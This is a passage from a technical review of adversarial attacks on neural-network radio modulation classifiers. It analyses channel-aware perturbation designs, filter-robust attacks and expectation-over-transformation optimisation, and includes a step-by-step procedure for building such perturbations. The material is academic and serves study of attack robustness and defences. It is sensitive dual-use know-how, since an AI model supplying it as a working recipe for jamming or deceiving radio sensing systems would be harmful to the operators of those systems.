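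One of Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller's two detection tests uses the peak-to-average power ratio, which is the highest power in a window divided by the mean. Each modulation has a characteristic distribution of this ratio, which a perturbation alters. With 200 windows per modulation, the test separated attacked from clean signals for all four modulations. With 50, it failed for 16-QAM. They expect the ratio to survive transmission because a channel treats high and low amplitudes alike. That holds for a channel that multiplies the whole signal by one coefficient, but echoes add delayed copies of the signal, which can change its peaks.

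Their second test, based on the spread of the classifier's output probabilities, separated the two groups more sharply. They say it will probably behave differently once a channel has distorted the signals, but they did not test this. *Adversarial examples in RF deep learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and Vanhoy, 2019), a conference version from later that year, examined how detection varies with the propagation channel and the waveform. That work concerns the defence and leaves open how much of the attack a channel would destroy.

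### The cost in bit errors

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal also interferes with the intended receiver. Flowers and colleagues therefore plotted classification accuracy against the bit error rate, the fraction of bits that receiver decodes wrongly. For BPSK and QPSK, they estimated how much more power the transmitter would need to match the bit error rate of an unperturbed link at an SNR of 10 dB.

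Decoding errors rise steeply with the number of states in a modulation scheme, because the states sit closer together at the same signal amplitude. A receiver decodes a symbol wrongly when something moves it across the boundary halfway to a neighbouring state. The table gives the distance to that boundary, with the signal's root-mean-square amplitude set to 1.

| Modulation | Distance to nearest boundary | Cost to the intended link |
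|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.00 | About 2 dB more power at an Es/Ej of 8 dB, and about 4 dB more at an Es/Ej of 4 dB |
| QPSK | 0.71 | About 4 dB more power to bring the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% |
| 8PSK | 0.38 | Bit errors even without noise at an Es/Ej of 8 dB or lower |
| 16-QAM | 0.32 | Bit errors even without noise at an Es/Ej of 8 dB or lower, reaching about 16% of bits at 4 dB and 25% at 0 dB |

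At an Es/Ej of 8 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is 0.40 on the same scale. If the receiver's filter passed all of it, a typical displacement would exceed the margin for 8PSK and 16-QAM but be well below it for BPSK and QPSK. This is a rough estimate, since the filter removes part of the perturbation and some symbols move further than others, but it agrees with the simulated results.

For BPSK at SNRs above 15 dB, a perturbation at an Es/Ej of 4 dB reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to about zero with no noticeable increase in bit errors. For 16-QAM, an attack that strong could harm the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper. Weaker perturbations suit 16-QAM better because they can still make the eavesdropper misclassify it when reception is good. For 8PSK, reducing the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% would require an error-correcting code unless the eavesdropper had poor reception.

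### Training a network to protect the link

The fast gradient sign method takes no account of the intended receiver. The only way to spare the link is to turn the perturbation down. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Communications Aware Adversarial Residual Networks for over the Air Evasion Attacks*, replaced it with a second neural network that learns to generate perturbations. This adversarial residual network takes the original signal and outputs the waveform to add to it. As DelVecchio describes the method, training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

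$$L_{\text{adv}} = p_s^2$$

$$L_{\text{comm}} = \text{EVM}^2 + I_s \, \text{EVM}$$

$$L_{\text{pwr}} = \max(0,\; L - E_s/E_p)^2$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability that the eavesdropper's classifier assigns to the true modulation. The error vector magnitude, EVM, is the distance between a clean symbol and its perturbed version, and $I_s$ is 1 if the perturbation changes the decoded symbol and 0 otherwise. $E_p$ is the perturbation's energy, and the third loss applies only when the signal-to-perturbation ratio falls below a chosen limit L. The designer can change the weights to favour evasion or reliable communication.

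*Adversarial RFML*, a Virginia Tech thesis, describes an attack that also uses models of the wireless channel, so that the perturbations still work after transmission. The "over the air" channel is again simulated, and the attack accounts for a real channel only to the extent that the model resembles it.

The follow-up, *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks* (2020), added error correction, which most real links use. A Hamming (7,4) code, for example, sends seven bits for every four bits of data and can correct an error in any one of them. The simulation included noise and shifted the eavesdropper's window by zero to eight samples, the range where the 2019 timing test had found the damage. It kept the intended receiver synchronised and did not include fading or a frequency offset.

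This version changed the communication loss to the bit error rate multiplied by the error vector magnitude. The bit error rate has no usable gradient, so the error vector magnitude provides the gradient's direction and the bit error rate scales it. When training includes an error-correcting code, the receiver computes the bit error rate after decoding. If the decoder corrects every error, the communication loss is zero however far the symbols have moved, so the network can use the code's spare capacity for evasion. DelVecchio reports that adding the Hamming code improved the intended link with little or no loss of evasion.

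Coding helps only when reception is already fairly good. For QPSK, the Hamming (7,4) code gives fewer errors than uncoded transmission only above an SNR of about 9 dB. DelVecchio also tested whether the learned perturbations depended on one particular eavesdropper. When training put little weight on limiting their power, the perturbations lowered the accuracy of networks with a different architecture and different training data to within about 1% of the result for the original eavesdropper. When training put more weight on low power, a network with a different architecture kept slightly more of its accuracy.

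### Perturbations that survive a filter

Training encouraged the adversarial residual network to put much of its perturbation energy outside the signal's band. The signal occupies only a small part of the sampled band, and the intended receiver filters out most of the rest, so perturbations there barely affect the link. An eavesdropper can apply a similar filter before classifying, which might defeat the attack. The 2019 tests of noise and offsets didn't include such a filter either, although Flowers and colleagues warned that a receiver could remove high-frequency perturbations.

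*Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* (DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley, 2020) replaced the power loss with one that compares the spectra of the perturbation and the signal. Measuring the difference with mean squared error barely improved on the old loss. Huber loss, which gives less weight to extreme differences, moved much more of the perturbation into the signal's band, but it also caused many more bit errors at the same weights. Giving communication more weight reduced the errors and preserved the spectrum's shape, though the eavesdropper then classified more signals correctly. The simulated channel added only noise, and the results don't include an eavesdropper with a filter.

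A simpler remedy, proposed in DelVecchio's thesis, is to perturb the symbols before the transmitter shapes them into a waveform. The transmitter's own pulse-shaping filter then confines the perturbation to the signal's band. In simulation, this hardly changed the spectrum and made both evasion and bit errors only slightly worse.

*Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, measured how an eavesdropper's filter affects attacks. They trained a classifier on 26 modulations and attacked stored signals with perturbations at 1% of the signal's power. The signals were sampled at 200 kHz and occupied about 135 kHz, and the filter matched that width. Four existing attacks fooled the classifier on 92% to 98% of signals without the filter and 41% to 45% with it.

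The filter lowered the perturbation-to-signal ratio by only 1.3 to 1.6 dB, and that loss of power alone seems too small to halve the success rate. The classifier may have been unusually sensitive to energy outside the signal's band, where clean examples contain little. The signals in the Virginia Tech tests occupied a much smaller share of their sampled bandwidth, so a filter matched to the signal's band would weaken an evenly spread perturbation by nearly 8 dB.

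The method in *Dual-Domain Constraints* passes the gradient through the expected filter at each of ten optimisation steps, so the attack concentrates on frequencies that the filter lets through. It then keeps the perturbation only at the moments in the window that most influence the classifier's decision. These perturbations fooled the classifier on 92.84% of signals without the filter and 90.17% with it. They also fooled it on at least 87% of signals with three other filter designs and at bandwidths of up to 155 kHz, so the attacker doesn't need to know the filter exactly. A transmitter can estimate the filter's likely width from the bandwidth of its own signal.

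Liu and colleagues' 2026 work on denoising cites a defence that suppresses high-frequency perturbation components and augments the training data. The 2025 results suggest that such a defence would do little against a perturbation designed to stay in the signal's band. However, energy in that band also passes through the intended receiver's filter, where it may cause bit errors, and *Dual-Domain Constraints* doesn't report bit error rates. Some of its stored signals had already passed through simulated fading, but the attack added the perturbation afterwards. The researchers left the effect of fading on the perturbation to future work.

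## Kim and colleagues' attacks with a known fading channel

The Virginia Tech tests sent the signal and the perturbation along one simulated path without fading. Kim and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, Virginia Tech and the company Intelligent Automation, gave the attacker a separate transmitter, so the perturbation reaches the classifier through its own fading channel. The attacker knows this channel exactly and shapes the perturbation to suit it. The conference version, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, appeared in 2020 and a longer journal version in 2021. Both use only simulated channels.

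### The attacker and the channel

Kim and colleagues write the two channels as diagonal matrices, $H_t$ for the transmitter's and $H_a$ for the attacker's, with one complex number for each of the window's 128 samples. The attacker's entry for sample k is

$$h_{a,k} = \left(\frac{d_0}{d}\right)^{\gamma} \psi \, h_{\text{ray},k}$$

The bracketed term is the path loss, with the attacker at ten times the reference distance $d_0$ and an exponent γ of 2.7. ψ is shadowing, the random loss from buildings and other obstacles, drawn from a lognormal distribution. The last factor is Rayleigh fading, with a new value for every sample. The target is VT-CNN2 and the signals come from RadioML 2016.10a, as in Sadeghi and Larsson's tests. The dataset's own simulated channel serves as $H_t$. Most results are for an SNR of 10 dB.

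The attacker knows the network's parameters, the samples the receiver would record without an attack, and all 128 values of $h_a$. The perturbation arrives aligned with the signal, sample by sample. The only limit is a power budget P at the attacker's transmitter.

### Three designs for a known channel

Let g again be the complex gradient of the loss at the receiver's input. To first order, the perturbation changes the loss by $\operatorname{Re}(g^H H_a r)$. The three designs use the budget differently.

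Channel inversion divides each sample of the direct-access perturbation by the channel, so that $r_k \propto g_k / h_{a,k}$. The perturbation then arrives in its intended shape. But a sample with a weak channel needs a lot of power, so the attacker has to scale down the whole waveform to stay within the power budget.

The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) design tolerates some distortion. It minimises $\lVert H_a r - c\,g \rVert^2$ subject to the budget, where c sets the size of the perturbation the attacker would like to deliver. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the power limit and setting the derivative to zero gives, for each sample,

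$$h_{a,k}^{*}\,(h_{a,k} r_k - c\,g_k) + \lambda r_k = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_k = \frac{c\, h_{a,k}^{*}\, g_k}{|h_{a,k}|^2 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 0, this is channel inversion. When λ is much larger than every $|h_{a,k}|^2$, the denominators are nearly equal, so $r_k$ is roughly proportional to $h_{a,k}^{*} g_k$. Increasing c on the same budget raises λ, which moves the design from channel inversion toward this second form. Kim and colleagues chose c by search and found that 1.2 worked better than 1.

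The third design goes straight to that second extreme:

$$r = \sqrt{P}\, \frac{H_a^{H} g}{\lVert H_a^{H} g \rVert}$$

Multiplying by the conjugate of the channel cancels the phase rotation at each sample and puts more power where the channel is strong. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an inner product to the product of the two lengths, shows why nothing can beat it to first order:

$$\operatorname{Re}(g^H H_a r) = \operatorname{Re}\big((H_a^H g)^H r\big) \le \lVert H_a^H g \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert \le \sqrt{P}\, \lVert H_a^H g \rVert$$

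Equality holds only when r points along $H_a^H g$ and uses the full budget. Kim and colleagues call this choice of r the maximum received perturbation power (MRPP) attack. That name is slightly misleading, and "matched design" describes the attack better, because an attacker who wanted only to maximise received power would put the whole budget on the sample with the strongest channel, whatever the gradient there.

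A two-sample window with a gradient of (1, 1), a channel of (j, 0.1) and unit power illustrates the differences. The channel rotates the first sample by 90° without weakening it and cuts the second to a tenth of its amplitude.

| Design | Transmitted | Received | Received power | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel ignored | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71j, 0.07) | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Inversion | (−0.10j, 0.995) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
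| MMSE with λ = 0.1 | (−0.71j, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.07) | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Matched | (−0.995j, 0.10) | (0.995, 0.01) | 0.99 | 1.005 |

With direct access, the gain would be 1.41. Inversion puts 99% of its power into the weak sample, and only 2% of its power reaches the receiver. The MMSE perturbation delivers as much power as the one that ignores the channel, but its gain is eleven times as large, entirely because it corrects the phase of the first sample.

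### Results for a single receiver

In the targeted version of the matched attack, the attacker uses Sadeghi and Larsson's search to find the wrong label that needs the least power, but then transmits at the full power budget instead of using only the power that label needs.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues sent Sadeghi and Larsson's perturbation through the fading channel without adapting it. At low perturbation-to-noise ratios (PNR), accuracy stayed close to its level with no attack. The matched design lowered accuracy substantially, and inversion was much less effective, as the two-sample example suggests. Later work treats the failure of unadapted perturbations as established. For instance, *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* (2026) repeats the finding when reviewing ways to hide a signal's modulation.

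An untargeted version did even better at most PNRs. It splits the power budget into equal steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and adds the steps into one waveform, since the attacker can transmit only once. Kim and colleagues attribute its advantage to having more directions to choose from, since a targeted attack on eleven classes has only ten. The untargeted attack also takes less computation. A version that took the same steps without the conjugate performed poorly.

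Knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the receiver's exact input. Kim and colleagues built universal perturbations from 40 inputs collected beforehand, applying Sadeghi and Larsson's principal-component method to matched perturbations. At high PNRs this beat channel inversion, even though the attacker using inversion knew the exact input. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses perturbations to a few numbers and rebuilds them, produced a stronger universal perturbation. Attackers who knew the exact input but only the channel's distribution did worse than both universal attacks. The journal paper also proposes randomised smoothing as a defence.

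### Fooling one receiver or several

Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers with independent fading, whose classifiers had the same design but were trained on different data. When the attacker gave all the weight to the first receiver, matching the perturbation to that receiver's channel, the perturbation had no effect on the second. The different training is unlikely to explain this, because a universal perturbation computed on a separately trained copy of the network worked about as well as one computed on the target itself.

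The first-order model accounts for this. A perturbation matched to receiver 1 reaches receiver 2 as $H_2 H_1^{H} g_1$, where the two channels' phases do not cancel. When the phases are independent at each of the 128 samples, the samples' contributions to the loss point in random directions and largely offset one another.

To fool both classifiers at once, the attacker can maximise a weighted sum of the two first-order gains. The same inequality gives the best direction:

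$$r \propto \sum_i w_i H_i^{H} g_i$$

In Kim and colleagues' joint design, the attacker tries each wrong label as a common target for all receivers and keeps the one that fools the most receivers. A simpler design computes a separate perturbation for each receiver and adds them together. The joint design was better at every PNR. Equal weights worked best when the two channels had the same distribution. When the second channel's Rayleigh parameter was twice the first's, the best weights were 2/3 for the first channel and 1/3 for the second, which was stronger.

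Attacking several receivers with one perturbation takes more power than attacking one. If $H_1^H g_1$ and $H_2^H g_2$ are equally long and at right angles, which is nearly true for independent channels, each receiver gets $1/\sqrt{2}$ of the gain it would get from a perturbation designed for it alone. Restoring the full gain takes twice the power, or m times the power for m receivers. On this estimate, broadcasting uses about as much energy as attacking the receivers in turn, although Kim and colleagues say it uses less. Broadcasting does make all the classifiers err on the same window, which would matter in Kim and colleagues' example of a user authentication system with sensors in several places.

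### Attacks with several antennas

In *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker several antennas but kept the total power fixed. The dataset, classifier and simulated fading stayed the same. Splitting the power among several single-antenna attackers brought no improvement, because they were not synchronised and did not aim for a common label.

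With two antennas at one attacker, the results depended on how the attacker divided the power:

- Giving more power to the antenna with the weaker channel was worse than using a single antenna.
- Giving more to the stronger channel was about as good as a single antenna.
- Using only the antenna that worked best over the whole window was slightly better.
- Switching to whichever antenna had the stronger channel at each sample was much the best.

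Adding more antennas improved the switching attack further, though less so at high PNRs.

The first-order model suggests that transmitting from all the antennas all the time would work better than switching between them. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to all the antennas together gives each one its own matched waveform, $r_i \propto H_i^H g$. The gain then depends on the sum of the antennas' channel powers at each sample, while switching uses only the largest. For two independent Rayleigh channels, each with an average power of 1, the sum averages 2 and the maximum averages 1.5. With four antennas, the averages are 4 and 2.08.

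Dividing power in favour of the stronger channel should have come close to this optimum, because the two antennas' average channel strengths barely differ over 128 independent samples. It may have fallen short because the printed algorithm applies its weights, which add up to 1, to amplitudes rather than power. Two weights of 0.5 then use only half the power budget and give the same first-order gain as a single antenna.

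The later paper *Adversarial Machine Learning for NextG Covert Communications Using Multiple Antennas* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2022) simulates a friendly jammer that makes an eavesdropper's detector report noise. The detector decides only whether a signal is present. Here every way of using two antennas beat a single one, and sample-by-sample switching again did best. The perturbation also reaches the intended receiver, where it can cause bit errors. In a single-antenna test with QPSK at an SNR of 3 dB and equal distances, keeping that receiver's bit error rate to 0.15 limited the PNR to −8 dB. At that PNR, the jammer hid the signal 65% of the time.

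### Whether PNR counts power before or after the channel

The journal paper doesn't say where it measures the perturbation's power, which affects how to interpret its curves. The ranking of the designs suggests that it measures power at the transmitter. At equal received power, inversion would be the best design to first order, because only inversion delivers a perturbation exactly along the gradient. It can do worse than the matched design only at equal transmitted power. The multi-antenna results also suggest measurement at the transmitter, since accuracy fell when the simulated fading became stronger on average at the same PNR. The 2022 paper states that PNR refers to the power at the jammer.

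The absolute values are harder to reconcile with this. The channel formula applies the exponent of 2.7 to amplitude, so a distance of 10 cuts the amplitude to 0.002 of its original value and the power by 54 dB. A perturbation that left the antenna 10 dB above the noise would arrive 44 dB below it, before fading and shadowing, and would be very unlikely to change many labels. The simulation may have compensated for the average path loss in a way the paper doesn't describe. Its curves can therefore be used to rank the designs, but not to work out how much power an attacker should transmit.

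In 2023, Sinha and Soysal of Virginia Tech addressed both points in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*. They noted that the standard path-loss formula gives a loss of power, so the amplitude should fall by the square root of that loss. At a distance of 10, this halves the loss to 27 dB. They also defined PNR by the power that reaches the receiver. They retested the matched design in simulation on the same dataset and classifier, starting from a universal perturbation built from 40 training signals.

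When the attacker knew the channel exactly, the attack worked about equally well with Rayleigh fading alone, with shadowing added, and with path loss added as well. It withstood path loss because the attacker increased its transmit power. To keep the received PNR at 0 dB, the attacker needed −24 dB at a distance of 1, 4 dB at 10 and 30 dB at 100, an increase of about 250,000 times in power from the nearest distance to the farthest. Raising the path-loss exponent from 2.7 to 4.9 at a distance of 10 required another 22 dB. Kim and colleagues' attacker had a fixed power budget, so it couldn't have increased its power this way.

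Sinha and Soysal also tested an attacker who knew only the distribution of the fading and assumed a distance of 10 and an exponent of 2.7. This attacker always transmitted at 4 dB. When the actual distance was 20 or 100, or the actual exponent was 4, the attack failed at intended PNRs of 0 dB and below, because the perturbation arrived about 8, 27 or 13 dB weaker than intended, respectively. If the receiver was closer than assumed, the attack succeeded but used more power than necessary, which made it easier to detect. Sinha and Soysal conclude that distance largely determines whether such attacks succeed. However, distance affects only the perturbation's strength, so an attacker with spare power can compensate for it, whereas extra power can't correct for an unknown phase.

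### Whether the fading includes a random phase

Kim and colleagues describe the fading as "Rayleigh(0,1)". A Rayleigh distribution describes the magnitude of a fading coefficient, which is a positive real number with no phase. If the simulation drew only magnitudes, the channel would never rotate the perturbation, and the test would leave out the impairment that does the most harm in the two-sample example.

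The papers are inconsistent about whether the channel is real or complex. Their equations treat it as complex and use its conjugate throughout, but the journal paper describes the multipliers in its untargeted MMSE design as real, which is possible only if the channel is real. The multi-antenna paper builds its combined channel from magnitudes alone, so with complex fading the switching attack would leave every phase uncorrected. The 2022 paper uses the channel value itself instead of the magnitude.

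The failure of the unadapted perturbation is the best evidence that the phase was random. If the fading changed only magnitudes and the gradient's energy were spread evenly, that perturbation would keep about 89% of the matched design's first-order gain, and roughly 1 dB more power would make up the difference. If each sample had an independent random phase, its gain would average zero, with a typical magnitude of about 6% of the matched design's. Accuracy stayed close to the no-attack level, which fits random phase much better, provided both attacks used the same transmit power. In Sinha and Soysal's own simulation, the phase is clearly uniformly random, because they draw the channel's real and imaginary parts separately from Gaussian distributions.

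### Fading that changes at every sample

A real channel rarely changes this fast. At a carrier frequency of 5 GHz, fading changes substantially when the path length shifts by about half a wavelength, or 3 cm. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, that takes 20 milliseconds. A receiver taking a million samples a second fills more than 150 windows in that time. For the fading to be independent from one sample to the next, something would have to move at about 30 kilometres per second.

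A slowly changing channel without distinct echoes is usually modeled as a single complex coefficient h for the whole window. Under that model, inversion, MMSE and matching all produce the same waveform, which is the direct-access perturbation with its phase rotated back by the angle of h. The matched design outperforms inversion only because the simulated channel varies within the window. It would also have an advantage if echoes made the channel vary with frequency, but Kim and colleagues' model omits echoes.

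Several of the other results also depend on this choice. With one coefficient per window, a third of the perturbations not adapted to the channel would still arrive close enough to the right phase to be useful, so ignoring the channel would weaken the attack less than it did in Kim and colleagues' tests. For the same reason, a perturbation meant for one receiver would often fool a second, making the attack much less selective. Choosing an antenna once per window would work as well as switching at every sample.

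Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the per-sample model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* first writes the channel as a single coefficient and then as a diagonal matrix with one value per sample, though these two forms describe very different channels.

### Synchronisation and the known input

The simulated perturbation always meets the signal at the intended sample and phase. In practice, any frequency offset between the radios makes a phase measurement go out of date. With a remaining offset of 100 Hz, the perturbation loses half its first-order effect within 1.7 milliseconds of the measurement, even if nothing has moved.

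The assumption that the attacker knows the receiver's input is even harder to justify. That input contains the signal after fading on its own channel, plus noise from inside the receiver that nobody outside can know in advance. Kim and colleagues write that an attacker who knows the input "consequently" knows the attacker's channel $h_a$. The input would reveal $h_a$ only if the attacker had already transmitted something and could see what the receiver recorded, because without an attack the input contains nothing that has travelled over that channel.

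In *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues relaxed this assumption for a simpler target, a simulated radio that transmits only when its neural network classifies the channel as idle. The attacker, who still knew the channel to the target, tried to make the network mistake a QPSK signal for noise, using a substitute network trained on signals received at the attacker's own position. When the attacker also computed the gradient from those signals instead of the target's true input, success dropped below that of the other methods and fell further as the PNR rose. Making a signal look like noise requires careful cancellation, so errors probably reduce success more here than they would against a modulation classifier. Training the substitute network on signals from a different location affected the results,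 but changing its architecture made almost no difference.

### How an attacker could learn the channel

An attacker can't measure $h_a$ by transmitting, because the measurement would have to be made at the receiver. The usual solution is to rely on reciprocity, which means that the channel is the same in both directions. Liu and colleagues' attacker used reciprocity to measure the channel from a base station's transmissions. *Flexible Physical Layer Security for Joint Data and Pilots* (2021) describes a scheme for protecting communications in which the receiver first sends a known pilot signal, and the transmitter uses it to work out the channel for its reply. An attacker could do the same with any target that transmits, such as a reactive jammer or the spectrum-sharing radio in Kim and colleagues' substitute-network test.

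A passive interceptor transmits nothing, not even a pilot, so the attacker never receives a signal that has travelled the path between them. The attacker can receive the communicating transmitter's signal, but that arrives over a different path. *An Overview of Physical Layer Security with Finite-Alphabet Signaling* (2018) describes security schemes that rely on an eavesdropper elsewhere observing a channel independent of the one between the two communicating radios, and the same independence protects the interceptor here.

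An attacker who knows the interceptor's position but hasn't measured the channel can estimate the path loss from the distance. But getting the phase right to within 60° at 5 GHz would require knowing the path length to within 1 cm, as well as the strength and length of every important reflection. The attacker also can't find the phase by trial and error, because an interceptor gives no sign of whether its classifier was wrong.

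Even when the target transmits, the attacker can only estimate the channel approximately. Reciprocity holds for the path between the antennas, but each radio's electronics add their own gain and phase. *On the Secrecy Rate of In-Band Full-duplex Two-way Wiretap Channel* (2024) lists such hardware differences and limited time for training signals among the reasons channel estimates stay uncertain. *Revisiting the Wireless Channel from Physical Layer Security Perspective* (2022) points out that when a channel changes quickly, its response during probing also differs from its response during transmission. This makes the per-sample model hard to reconcile with a known channel. If the fading took a new, independent value at every sample, any measurement would be out of date one sample later, and the attacker could never know the 128 values that the matched design requires.

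*Intelligent Disruption* (2026), which attacks radios built from neural networks, trains a generator to keep up with a moving target by producing a new perturbation for the current state of the attack channel. This shortens the time between measuring the channel and using the result, but the attacker still has to make the measurement. Against a silent interceptor, the attacker can't do that and has to choose a waveform without knowing the channel.

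## Attacks built from a distribution of channels or phases

An attacker who can't measure the channel may still know the rough distance to the receiver, how strongly signals fade there, and that every phase is equally likely. They can then look for one waveform that works well on average over channels with these properties. Kim et al. and Bahramali et al. both tested this approach against modulation classifiers over simulated channels.

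### Expectation over transformation

The general method, expectation over transformation, comes from computer vision. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to fool image classifiers with printed objects, which people photograph from many angles and in changing light. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working after a small change of viewpoint. The method applies random changes during the optimisation and maximises the attack's average success over them.

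For a radio attack on a separate path, let c(s, r) be what the classifier receives when the transmitter sends s, the attacker sends r, and a random draw c fixes both channels and the noise. With f for the classifier, y for the true label and P for the power budget, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\lVert r \rVert^2 \le P} \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[ L\big(f(c(s, r)),\, y\big) \big]$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network, so the attacker estimates it by sampling:

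1. Start from a small random waveform r.
2. Draw a batch of B channels from the assumed distribution.
3. Pass s and r through each simulated channel, run the classifier on each result and compute the loss.
4. Trace each loss back through the classifier and the channel to get its gradient with respect to r, then average the B gradients. For a channel matrix $H_a$, each one is $H_a^H g$, the direction that an attacker who knew the channel would choose.
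5. Take a small step along the average and, if r now exceeds the power budget, scale it down.
6. Repeat from step 2 with new channels until the average loss stops rising, then measure success on channels that played no part in the design.

To make the perturbation universal, the attacker also draws a different signal s each time. Restuccia and colleagues average over signals this way in their attack on several waveforms at once.

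Drawing new channels during optimisation matters because a waveform optimised on a few fixed channels may exploit their peculiarities. Athalye and colleagues drew new transformations at every step where they could. For 3D objects, which take longer to render, they used batches of 40 and reused up to 80% of each batch.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports that its two-dimensional images received the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of random transformations. A printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a printed baseball as an espresso in 59. The attack only approximated the real variation in lighting, camera noise and printing colours, so the assumed distribution doesn't have to be exact. The paper also found that a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation, which in radio means more power.

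A high average loss across channels doesn't guarantee frequent errors. Suppose waveform A gives a loss of 15 on a fifth of channels and 0.1 on the rest, while waveform B gives 2.5 on all of them. A has the higher average, about 3.1, but fools the classifier on only a fifth of channels. B fools it on every channel, because a loss of 2.5 means the correct label has a probability of about 8%. With eleven labels, the other ten share the remaining 92%, so at least one of them must be more probable than the correct label. Capping the loss during optimisation would stop a few extreme channels from dominating the average.

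### Why a random phase cancels the first-order effect

Phase is especially hard to average over. A perturbation aimed along the gradient g has no first-order effect on average when its phase θ is uniformly random, and for a fixed input the same is true of any other waveform r:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Re}(g^{H} e^{j\theta} r)\big] = \operatorname{Re}\big(g^{H} r \; \mathbb{E}_\theta[e^{j\theta}]\big) = 0$$

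When the phase $\theta$ is uniformly random, $e^{j\theta}$ averages to zero, and so does the first-order effect of a perturbation on the classifier's output. This is true for each input, so averaging over many inputs doesn't help. A perturbation that works at a random phase therefore has to rely on the classifier's nonlinearity.

Part of that nonlinearity is the curvature of the loss. Let u be the perturbation written as 256 real numbers, u′ the same perturbation rotated by 90°, and K the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The rotated perturbation is u cos θ + u′ sin θ. Because cos²θ and sin²θ each average one half and their cross term averages zero,

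$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\Delta L] \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\left(u^{T} K u + u'^{T} K u'\right)$$

When the phase is unknown, the attacker does best with a waveform along which the loss curves upwards strongly both before and after a 90° rotation. The resulting gain in loss is proportional to the perturbation's power, whereas the first-order gain from a phase-aligned perturbation is proportional to its amplitude. Cutting the power by 10 dB removes 90% of the gain with unknown phase and 68% of the gain with aligned phase, so not knowing the phase reduces the effectiveness of weak perturbations most.

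The choice of a label is also nonlinear, even if the scores change linearly. Suppose the correct label leads its only rival by a margin m, and the perturbation can reduce that lead by at most a. At phase θ the lead is m − a cos θ. When a exceeds m, the fraction of phases that produce an error is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{m}{a}\right)$$

An attacker with twice the amplitude needed at the ideal phase, or 6 dB more power, succeeds a third of the time. More power raises the success rate towards one half but not above it. This limit does not apply when there are several wrong labels, because phases that push the signal away from one wrong label may push it towards another.

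The cancellation also affects the sampling algorithm. The exact average gradient is zero at r = 0, so step 1 starts from a random waveform. Near that point, averaging over B random phases leaves a remainder of about $1/\sqrt{B}$ of the full gradient, or 32% for ten draws. An optimiser that follows this remainder is fitting the particular phases drawn. Evenly spaced phases, such as 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, would remove the remainder.

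On a shared path the effects need not cancel, because the signal rotates too.

### Kim and colleagues' principal direction

In the first of Kim and colleagues' limited-knowledge attacks, the attacker knows the input exactly but only the distribution of the fading. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* introduced the method. The attacker draws N channels from the fading distribution and designs a perturbation for each one as if it were the real channel. The attacker then stacks the perturbations in a matrix and transmits their first principal component at full power. If the input is also unknown, the attacker pairs each simulated channel with a different signal collected beforehand.

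In the journal version, the attacker also uses the variational autoencoder to compress simulated channels, averages the compressed forms, and expands the average into one representative channel. The attacker then matches a perturbation to that channel.

Both methods solve many separate problems first and combine the answers afterwards. Neither checks how the combined waveform performs across the channels, which is what expectation over transformation optimises. A principal component is the unit vector v that maximises

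$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (v^{T} r_n)^2$$

where $r_n$ is the perturbation designed for channel n. This measures how well v lines up with the individual perturbations and contains no loss at all.

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses both approaches against neural networks that decode error-correcting codes. One attack repeatedly steps up the gradient of the average loss. The other computes a single direction from the gradients' second-moment matrix, which avoids recalculating many gradients at every step. This second attack is reasonable when one direction dominates, but it can't adjust as the perturbation grows and the gradients change.

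Squaring also discards the sign. If v is a principal component then so is −v, and Kim and colleagues' algorithm has no rule for choosing between them. When the individual perturbations mostly point the same way, one sign raises the loss and the other lowers it, so an attacker should try both on simulated channels. The sign makes no difference when the phase is uniformly random, because the channel is as likely to reverse v as to leave it unchanged.

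The principal-component method has a more serious weakness when each channel is a single coefficient with a random phase. Each $r_n$ is then the direct-access perturbation rotated by a different angle. The average of the $r_n$ is close to zero, which correctly indicates that no waveform works to first order. The principal component, however, is still a rotated copy of the direct-access perturbation at full power. It may cause errors at favourable phases, but the method does not make it robust to the others.

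In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the fading takes a new value at every sample. If those values are complex Gaussian, as in standard Rayleigh fading, a fixed waveform $r$ arrives as independent Gaussian noise whose average power at sample k is proportional to $|r_k|^2$. The attacker controls only the noise's average power at each sample. Knowing the exact input would then help the attacker very little.

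This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the exact input. The ranking might change if the channel stayed constant over each window, because a perturbation designed for the exact input would then often arrive close to the right phase. The comparison also doesn't show how much a better method could recover without knowing the channel, because Kim and colleagues didn't optimise the average loss directly.

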